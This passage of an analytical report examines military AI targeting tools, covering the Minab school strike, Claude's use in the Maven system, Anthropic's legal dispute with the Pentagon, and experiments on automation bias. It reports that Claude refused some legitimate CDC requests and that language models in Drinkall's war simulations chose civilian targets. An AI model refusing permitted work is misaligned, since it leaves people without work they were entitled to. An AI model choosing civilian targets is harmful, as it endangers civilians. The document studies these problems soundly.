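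Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches a circle around a target for civilian sites such as schools, hospitals and housing. Users choose the size of the circle and how many times to run the check. The search always includes the US military's No Strike List of protected places, which can be out of date, and commanders decide whether to add other data.

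A check like this would have found the school only if one of the chosen data sets contained it. The analyst's 2019 note would not have helped unless somebody had connected the system that held it. It is not public whether Central Command ran the check on the Minab base, or which data it used. But a user whose check found no school could conclude that none was nearby, when the result meant only that none appeared in the data sets searched.

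Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information and even an internet search would have turned up the school. He reports that reviewers who notice something odd can request a computer vision comparison of old and new satellite images, though it is unclear whether anyone did so here. He is probably right that software could have caught the error, but a reviewer first had to suspect that something was wrong, and had little reason to because the file still described the building as part of a base.

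Some headlines blamed AI more than the evidence supports. Erfan (2026) is titled *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but it lists the same four factors as Bloomberg, and overreliance on AI is only one of them. From what officials have told reporters, the outdated record best explains why the school became a target, and poor checking best explains why nobody corrected the record. Misplaced trust in Maven seems to have contributed to the poor checking, but there is no published basis for estimating how much.

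### Fewer people to check

Cuts to the staff who worked on reducing civilian harm may have mattered as much as the software. In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to reduce such harm, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reported in July that Central Command's team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one.

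Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year, though some officials may have been defending their own work. Such a team is supposed to find out when a building has become a school. Nine more people might have found the school's website, but they would have had a very long list to get through.

On 16 September, three days before Bloomberg's report, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Critics there warned that the software may move faster than people can authenticate its targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Defense One had drawn the same lesson from Minab in March.

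Minab supports the point about approval better than the point about speed. If the people who approved the target relied on the same outdated record as everyone else, their approval added almost nothing. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado was in a similar position. The record on the school had been wrong for about ten years, so a slower process using it would have made the same mistake unless somebody had spent the extra time looking at newer images or searching the web.

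Speed can still multiply errors of this kind. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that only copies existing military tasks can make the same errors faster. If one record in 200 on an old target list were out of date in a way that put civilians at risk, a force striking ten targets a day would hit one of those targets about every three weeks. A force striking 1,000 a day would hit about five on the first day.

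Lewis worries more about whether anyone checks the results afterwards than about whether a person or a machine made the decision. He also said that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to include features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get those features.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. AI now officially has a role close to the one some of the command's staff had assumed Maven already had. Whether it would catch another mistake like the one at Minab depends largely on whether the software has access to notes like the one from 2019.

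## What is the designed function of a general-purpose language model in military use?

By 2026 the Maven Smart System included a large language model, which helped users summarise and sort intelligence. A large language model is software that learns patterns from vast amounts of text so that it can write, summarise and answer questions. If someone connects it to other programs, it can also carry out tasks with little supervision. Until some time in 2026 the model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude.

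It is hard to say what Claude was designed to do for the military. Patriot's engineers had particular aircraft in mind, and Maven's first developers wanted software that recognised objects in drone video. Anthropic, by contrast, trained Claude for general use, so most of its designed function in the military came from the company that built it into a larger system, the officials and lawyers who settled the contract, and whoever typed the request.

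*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites NIST, the US standards institute, which says "deployment bias" happens when people use an AI model in ways its developers did not intend. This definition works for a program that finds flooded buildings, but it is much harder to apply to a model whose developers meant it to help with almost anything.

### Who decides what the model is for?

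The developer partly determines a model's function in training. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its requests, presumably because some questions that are routine for a disease specialist look alarming from a member of the public. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the arrangement to suit the CDC's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic also makes a separate line of models for national security users, called Claude Gov. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov through other companies' platforms since March 2025.

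The company that builds a general-purpose model into a product, known as the integrator, gives the model a narrower job. Scale AI adapted Meta's Llama 3 into Defense Llama, which analyses adversaries and generates courses of action, the options that a staff puts to its commander. Scale AI is also one of the contractors on Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to build software that drafts operation plans and orders. In both cases, the integrator is more the tool's designer than the company that trained the model is.

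A usage policy then excludes some jobs. Anthropic's covers "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", which is about the closest thing a language model has to a written statement of its designed function. By January 2026, the version for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

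A supplier can change its policy without changing the model. Drinkall notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta all removed bans on military use from their policies in 2024 or soon after. Such a change could bring a staff officer's existing use of a model within its designed function.

In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an anonymous US official says of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for using commercial models in unclassified work, "I'll use it for anything I can." The official had told staff not to bring in any product that they had not run through AI at least once. Probasco and colleagues predicted in 2024 that people would use chat-based tools for tasks nobody had validated them for. One official's account does not prove them right, but an order to use AI on every product makes it very likely that they are.

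### What is established about military use?

Official records provide more detail about the military's access to language models than about the tasks it uses them for. The district court treated it as undisputed that US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and that in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. D.C. Circuit judges wrote in April 2026 that the Pentagon had begun using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Pentagon's technology, has confirmed that Maven's users work with language models. Contracts give some evidence of purpose because they describe what the Pentagon wanted to buy, but they don't show how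 staffs used it.

Most of the detail about daily work comes from the press. The BBC reported that the Pentagon had used Claude through Maven to analyse intelligence data, in a story that Prensa Libre carried as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Evidence on staff drafting comes largely from anonymous officials like those Vincent cites.

Another of those officials was less impressed with GenAI.mil, which could not be connected to an inbox or to other programs. The official paid for Claude at home and estimated that 20 minutes with it produced as much as four hours on government systems. A similar gap in tools once led Air Force pilots to write their own planning software. This one would tempt some people to move work onto a private computer, though the official did not admit to doing so. The official also said it was impossible to build agents (models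 that carry out tasks on their own) on GenAI.mil, but a Navy photograph from July 2026 shows the platform's task force teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them. Perhaps access varied between users, or the training covered features that the software did not yet have.

None of this gives a rate of use or of error, or says how carefully anyone checks a summary before it reaches a commander.

### What can the supplier see?

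Anthropic can see almost nothing of how the Pentagon uses its models. The district court found that it cannot read the prompts. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. The usage policy is therefore only a contractual restriction, and Anthropic would probably learn that an analyst had broken it only if someone told the company.

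Anthropic cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivery. It has to train a new model to change Claude's behaviour, and the Pentagon and the cloud companies test that model before approving it for use. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests.

A pilot visited FalconView's engineers every month and told them what he needed. Anthropic is publicly known to have asked about a military use only once, and the question did a lot of damage. An Anthropic executive asked about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of an appeals court's opinion. Press reports in the court record said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and its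 chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

The Pentagon's records do not show whether the executive was asking if the operation was ethical, if it was legal or if Claude could do the job. Michael wrote that the question had "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Developers have to ask such questions to learn whether a tool suits its use, but officials in the middle of an operation may reasonably take one as a sign that the developer is starting to refuse.

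### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The district court later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national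 security and the second treated it as essential to it.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March, under two laws. Yet on the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

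Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each law involved has its own route of appeal. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. The administration then took steps that let government employees and contractors keep using Claude, AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reported. But on 8 April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. The court was unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war to spare one company a financial loss, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

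The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |
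| Why the Pentagon acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Effect | Designation set aside | Designation stays in force |

The two courts disagree less about the meaning of "risk" than their rulings suggest. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, and held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. The courts conflict over why the Pentagon acted. Dissenting judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought "manipulate" implied deception, because the same list of verbs includes "sabotage". She did not think it covered a contractor that openly enforced its own terms, and warned that the next supplier would face the same choice as Anthropic.

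The 180 days ended at the start of September. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched months earlier. He said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whoever made it. By 5 October, according to the BBC, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not disrupted operations. Michael and Sankar both had an interest in describing a smooth transition.

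On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse wrote that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

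### Who should set the limits?

Anthropic gave two kinds of reason for its restrictions, one of them technical. The company had trained and tested Claude, and did not believe the model could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough when a mistake would be grave. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits reflected the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not an attempt to second-guess how it conducted operations.

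Anthropic's other concern was rights. It argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it could not accept the terms.

The Pentagon objected mainly to a company having any say over lawful operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over the military and said such decisions belong to the president and the American people. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer objects that commanders cannot plan with confidence if the supplier of a tool they depend on keeps control over some lawful uses.

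Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. If that is accurate, a commander might have had to wait for a company's answer during an attack, so the Pentagon's refusal is understandable.

The weakest part of the government's case is its fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle. Nobody produced evidence that it could, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The appeals court had a better argument about future versions, because Anthropic shapes each new model through training and the Pentagon cannot use an old one forever. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk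 Label*.

The CDC's experience gives that worry some support, since the model refused legitimate work without anyone intending harm. The Pentagon's tests should catch many such refusals before a model goes into service, though probably not the rare ones. The worry applies to every supplier, including those that accept "any lawful use", because their models can still behave unpredictably.

Even Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes. The lawsuits are about whether the Pentagon can also label a company a security risk for insisting on its own terms.

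An "any lawful use" clause settles who has the authority to decide, but not whether the model is good enough for the job. Without the supplier's limits, someone in the armed forces has to work out what the model is not ready for and tell its users. The Army did this in 1984, when it told Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode. The armed forces know their own work better than Anthropic does and might well write better limits, but the clause does not require them to write any.

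### What happens to officers' judgement?

Those limits would matter less if officers were good at deciding for themselves when to trust a model. Paul Lushenko, a political scientist and Army officer, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about this in October 2023 (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). In a conjoint experiment, the officers judged imaginary AI systems for strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. The systems' features varied so that Lushenko could work out which ones affected the officers' answers. He defined trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably.

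The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was more precise, when a human kept some control and when there was international oversight. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the chance of success. Differences between ranks were small. Lushenko takes the results as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. He adds that senior British officers weighed similar factors in a study by Miron and colleagues, and that he and Sparrow had earlier found that military personnel distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room.

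These answers are sensible, but they are about hypothetical systems. An officer who prefers human control in a survey may still pass on a fluent summary late at night without opening the reports behind it. Most of the features in the survey are also hard to observe in a language model, whose precision on a given question is unknown. The survey predates the Pentagon's use of Claude, so few of the officers can have had much experience with such a model at work.

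Lushenko recognises that people may adopt AI because they see others using it or because their leaders expect it. The official who rejected any work that had not been run through AI created that expectation. The rule was partly meant to make staff learn a new skill, which is reasonable, but it gives them no practice in deciding when not to use the model.

If a staff officer relies on the model, its own tendencies matter more. Drinkall tested these tendencies in 90 simulated crises across three regions, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Copies of the models played rival nations and chose their actions over several turns. Drinkall counted how often the models attacked civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid, and scored each strike by its expected civilian deaths.

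All three models chose some civilian targets. Llama averaged 3.47 per simulation and Gemini averaged 0.90. The average expected toll of a strike rose from 16.5 civilians in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

The three models are now old, and Drinkall used the public versions, without the changes an integrator would make for military customers. Drinkall does not claim to predict how the adapted versions behave or to know the correct decision in each crisis. The models acted alone, so the results cannot show how many of their bad choices a staff would have caught.

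Llama picked nearly four times as many civilian targets as Gemini in the same kind of exercise. This difference is more useful than the totals because it shows that replacing one model with another can change the advice a staff receives, even if the screen looks the same. Michael compared Maven's new models with Claude and said that users liked ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Neither users' preference nor speed shows whether the new models give better advice about what to strike.

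## How do military personnel respond to machine advice in experiments?

Lushenko asked officers which features would make them trust an AI system. Three other teams gave military personnel advice that seemed to come from a machine and recorded how they responded. Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the advice came from a machine than when it came from a person. American cadets seldom made mistakes because they followed a machine's advice, and labels from a mock AI system had no detectable effect on Australian trainee officers.

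A person's response to a machine's advice can show whether they trust the machine only if the advice differs from their own initial judgment. For example, an operator who has already decided that an aircraft is hostile will keep that answer when a screen labels it hostile, whether or not she trusts the machine.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the Journal of Conflict Resolution, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the plan was for participants to assess intelligence about a target from either an AI system or human analysts.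 The researchers thought people might defer to the machine because it seemed objective, or might prefer humans because they worried about the machine's limits and who would answer for its errors.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), written by one of the researchers, reports that participants approved strikes more readily if human intelligence officers, and not a machine, had supplied the information, especially if the strike would do a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study's abstract, reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), makes the weaker claim that "explainable AI" features, which show users what a recommendation is based on, reduced the aversion to machine advice.

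Neither the abstract nor the essay gives the size of the gap. The size matters because a fall in approvals from 60 to 55 per cent would hardly change a bombing campaign, while a fall from 60 to 30 per cent would halve it.

Whether the gap should count as algorithm aversion is also debatable. The researchers compared how often people approved strikes, and an officer who hesitates over a strike that would kill many civilians may well be right. Calling the hesitation an error would require knowing that following the machine gave better results.

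Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, and criticises legal scholars for assuming that officers will approve whatever a machine recommends. He is right that the scholars had little evidence for this. But people can prefer human advice and still rely too much on both human and machine advice. Suppose humans and a machine each propose 100 strikes, half of them based on bad intelligence, and officers approve 80 of the humans' proposals and 70 of the machine's. The officers trust the machine less, but at least 20 of the machine's proposals they approve are based on bad intelligence.

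The results seem to conflict with the testimony of Israeli officers who said they approved Lavender's targets in seconds, but both could be accurate. Those officers described rules that let them skip the checks, whereas people in an experiment can refuse without consequences and know that researchers will look at their answers.

Officers' reluctance to approve individual strikes may also do little to limit the total number. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If officers approved 80 per cent of the targets from the human process but only 40 per cent of those from the AI system, they would approve 80 strikes a year with the former and 7,300 with the latter. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or attack every lawful target, and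 that software is removing this limit. Shereshevsky presents this as theory, not as a finding.

### West Point cadets and aircraft identification

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) used a task with known right answers, which an experiment needs to measure mistakes. They tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians who had done the same task in 2022. Lauren Kahn was also the lead author of the 2024 paper that called the Vincennes shootdown a case of bias against automation.

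Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by checking the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail against a guide. They practised five times with no time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds, with a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft obscured. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

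After answering, the participant usually received a second opinion and could then change the answer. The opinion came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers decided at random whether it was right. They also described the source either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or as still being in testing.

The paper gives two pairs of figures for how often people followed wrong AI advice. The first is 3.9 per cent for cadets and 9.0 per cent for civilians, and the second is 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The first pair divides the mistakes by all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The second comes from a statistical model of 870 rounds in which the advice was wrong. Since the advice was wrong about half the time, counting only those rounds would roughly double the first pair to 7.8 and 18.0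 per cent, close to the model's figures.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All such rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which the participant switched to a wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all such rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of half of them | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Modelled rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds counted as algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

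The modelled rates are the better guide to what happens when a machine gives bad advice. Bad advice misled cadets about one time in twelve and civilians more than one time in six. The 95 per cent intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians, do not overlap. These rates somewhat understate how persuasive the advice was, because in some rounds the participant was already wrong and the machine agreed.

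### Did the cadets reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the civilians'. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, and that whatever protected cadets from over-reliance did not make them more open to good advice.

The 44 per cent figure cannot support either conclusion. It represents 229 of 516 rounds, and the AI's advice was right in only about half of the 516, or roughly 258. If all 229 were refusals of good advice, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 229 of those 258 rounds, or 89 per cent. But cadets got 77 per cent right in practice, and random guessing would have got 50 per cent right. The 229 must therefore include many rounds in which the cadet's first answer was right, the AI's advice matched it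 and the cadet kept it.

The researchers apparently counted every round in which the advice was right and the participant did not switch. By that measure, a group that ignored the advice would score about 50 per cent. Both groups rarely changed their answers, so both scored slightly below 50. Their similar scores are therefore weak evidence that they were equally averse.

Cadets refused good advice in at most 229 rounds, and probably in far fewer. If the advice was right in exactly 258 rounds, they switched to the right answer in about 29 of them. If their first answers were also as accurate as in practice, about 59 of the 258 rounds began with a wrong answer, so cadets accepted a needed correction about half the time and refused one in about 30 rounds. The comparison with the 20 rounds in which they followed bad advice would then be 30 to 20 instead of 229 to 20. This estimate is rough,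 because the test rounds were harder than practice and a dozen more or fewer rounds with right advice would change it considerably.

Even the real refusals may not show distrust. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that someone who keeps a first answer may simply be confident in it. That confidence was reasonable, because the researchers had set the machine to be right only half the time. A cadet who was right in three rounds out of four would have done much worse by always following the advice than by ignoring it, though the cadets had no way of knowing that.

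### Why did cadets do better than civilians?

The experiment by Kahn and colleagues did not test any training. It did not measure cadets before and after a course, or compare cadets who had taken one with cadets who had not. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and military decisions helped, but say that they cannot prove it. Defense One nevertheless presented the study as good news that cadets "can be trained to be more appropriately skeptical" of AI.

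Their own model gives this explanation little support. Cadets scored much higher than civilians on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience (0.41 against 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1), but the index did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The civilians came from Horowitz and Kahn's 2024 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which did find a link. In that study, people who knew a little about AI were the most prone to over-trust it, and those who knew more were better at judging when to rely on it. Perhaps 870 rounds were too few to detect the same pattern, or something else about the cadets mattered more.

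One possible explanation for the gap is skill at the task. Civilians got 52 per cent right in practice, barely better than guessing between two options. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have good reason to accept a second opinion, especially from a source described as extensively tested. Some of the civilians may also not have been trying very hard. The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five attempts are a crude measure of skill because someone guessing every time would get at least four right nearly one time in five.

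The three-year gap between the samples is another problem. The researchers argue that telling two aircraft apart is no easier in 2025 than in 2022, and that the average person's knowledge of AI has not changed much. The first point is sound, but the second is doubtful because far more people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes by 2025, so the words "AI algorithm" may have meant something different to the cadets. The samples also differed in nationality and sex (72 per cent of the cadets were men, against 43 per cent of the civilians). Fewer than half of the 529 cadets the course director emailed completed the survey, which earned them a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of their course mark.

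The most encouraging result is that cadets seem to have considered the source's reliability, as users should, when deciding whether to change their minds. The only information they had about it was the researchers' description of how far the source had been tested. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the source was extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. Whether the source was a machine or a person made almost no difference (6.5 against 6.1 per cent). Among the civilians, neither the described testing nor the type of source had a significant effect.

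The cadets' attitudes fit this behaviour. They were more excited about AI than civilians were, and also more worried about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians agreed.

### Australian trainees and AI labels

The Australian experiments came closer to a combat task. In August and September 2024, researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra tested 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues) gives the full results. Each trainee played a gunner operating a remote weapon from a shelter to protect colleagues 500 metres away. In 12 video clips, a stranger appeared carrying either a weapon or something harmless, and the trainee could click a mouse to shoot. The rules allowed trainees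 to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

Some clips had text labels, which could be right or wrong, and others had none. The labels imitated Athena AI, a commercial product that finds and names objects in video. In the first round, with 54 trainees, the labels made no difference. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need the labels, so they darkened and blurred it and tested another 27 trainees. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still had no statistically significant effect.

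What the stranger was carrying mattered much more. In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. With clear footage, military clothing and a wrong label, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent for the rifle and 32 per cent for the camera, meaning that about two in three trainees would have shot a person holding a camera. A correct label could have been very useful for the camera, but the researchers' model cannot show whether it helped because it estimates one average effect of labels across both objects.

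The researchers also conclude that trainees hesitated to fire. They write that with clear footage, trainees chose correctly 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 per cent of the time when they should have fired. But about half the clips showed a weapon, so overall accuracy should be about 82.5 per cent, not the 77.6 per cent they report. The numbers fit better if 96.1 per cent of the decisions to hold fire were correct and 68.9 per cent of the decisions to shoot were. Trainees would then have fired in about two-thirds of the clips, although only about half showed a weapon. This would also be consistent with what happened to the person with the camera.

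The experiment found no clear effect of the labels, but its samples were too small to rule out quite a large one. With blurred footage, trainees had an estimated 87 per cent chance of correctly shooting a person carrying a rifle when the label was wrong, and about 70 per cent when there was no label. This difference might have been statistically significant with more than 27 trainees. Any label, even a wrong one, may have drawn attention to the object.

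In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an Australian Army Journal article about the same experiments, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues offer two explanations for the trainees' indifference. The researchers had warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels entirely. People also tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar device. Dobos and colleagues criticize both optimists and pessimists about military AI for assuming that soldiers will pay attention to it.

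### Why do the results differ?

The best explanation for the low rates of over-reliance is that participants could usually check the advice. The Australians could watch the stranger themselves, and the cadets had a guide to compare with the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder rounds from their measure of automation bias because nobody could verify the advice when a feature was hidden. Excluding them was a reasonable way to identify clear mistakes, but armed forces most need a decision-support system when they cannot see the target, as was the case for the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado.

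People seem much easier to sway under those conditions. Lushenko cites an experiment on simulated decisions to kill, in which participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians under uncertainty. When a robot randomly disagreed with them, they reversed their identifications in most cases, and their accuracy fell sharply. The difference from the cadets probably comes more from how well people could check the answer than from whether they were in the military, although no experiment has separated the two.

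The stakes may explain the Israeli result. Participants there were most reluctant to follow the machine when a strike threatened many civilians, and Shereshevsky connects this with earlier research that found people avoided relying on machines for high-risk decisions. But high stakes need not make people reluctant to follow a machine. In the Israeli scenarios, approving the strike was the obvious way to do terrible harm, whereas a Patriot crew that sees a missile coming towards it may fear that refusing the computer's advice will get people killed. An officer might therefore distrust software that recommends bombing a house and trust software that warns of an attack, even if both are equally accurate.

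The effect of time pressure is harder to determine. The cadets had seconds to respond and the Australian clips lasted about 20 seconds, yet neither group relied heavily on the machine. Kahn and colleagues combined their time limits with different amounts of obscured detail and do not report a separate effect of time.

The participants also received different kinds of information about the machine. The Australians heard that it could be wrong and the cadets heard how far its testing had got, both of which concern its general reliability. The Israelis who received more detail could consider the particular recommendation, which is more useful than considering general reliability if the detail is accurate and the officer has time to read it. For example, an officer who sees that a man is on the list because of one phone call can decide that one call is not enough.

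Explanations can also mislead. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple, or that demanded too much thought, made misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who knew little about AI. In the Israeli study, explanations narrowed the gap between approval of human and machine advice, but that is an improvement only if the additional recommendations people approved were sound. According to the study's abstract, explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations", which is better evidence of a benefit than the smaller gap.

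### Routine use, orders and missed alerts

Each cadet made ten decisions in a survey that took about 12 minutes, and each Australian trainee made 12 decisions. Neither group could develop the habits of an operator who has used the same system every day for months. The cadets did not learn during the test rounds whether the AI had been right, so they could not come to trust it through experience.

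The AI in the West Point experiment was also wrong about half the time, much more often than any system that would be fielded. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who checks a tool that is right 99 times in 100 will almost always find nothing wrong, and may gradually stop checking. The rates of 8 and 18 per cent are therefore a poor guide to reliable systems, where over-reliance could be considerably worse.

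None of the participants had a commander waiting for an answer or a daily quota of targets to produce. Kahn and colleagues point out that if official procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the resulting mistakes come from the organisation's decisions, not from the operator's bias. They suggest testing this in the laboratory with teams. They also want experiments with sergeants, mid-career officers and members of other services, since a cadet's answers may not predict what a tired staff officer will do.

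The experiments also don't measure the other half of automation bias, in which people overlook a danger because the machine failed to flag it. In the few West Point rounds without advice, participants could not revise their answers, so the researchers could not measure such omissions. The Australian clips without labels came closer, but they lacked the whole overlay, so trainees had no reason to think that the AI had checked the stranger and found no weapon. To measure missed alerts, researchers would need a system that labels most objects correctly but leaves out one that matters. The strike on the school at Minab seems to have involved a missed alert of this kind.

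## Which organisational pressures move use away from design?

Crews and staffs, unlike the people in those experiments, work under superiors who choose the default settings and decide how many targets they want and how long people train before moving to another post. These pressures can change how people use a tool even if nobody means to depart from its design.

### Similar machines with opposite defaults

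The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis do much the same job, and both can fire without a human command. In a 2024 paper on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues compared what the systems can do with how each service operated them.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer identifies aircraft | Automatic identification mode | Three sets of rules that crews can switch on separately |
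| Computer recommends, person fires | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" |
| Computer fires unless a person stops it | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" |
| Service's preference | Automatic, in guidance from 2002 | Human decisions |
| Mistaken shootdowns in the comparison | British Tornado and US F-18, 2003 | Iranian airliner, 1988 |

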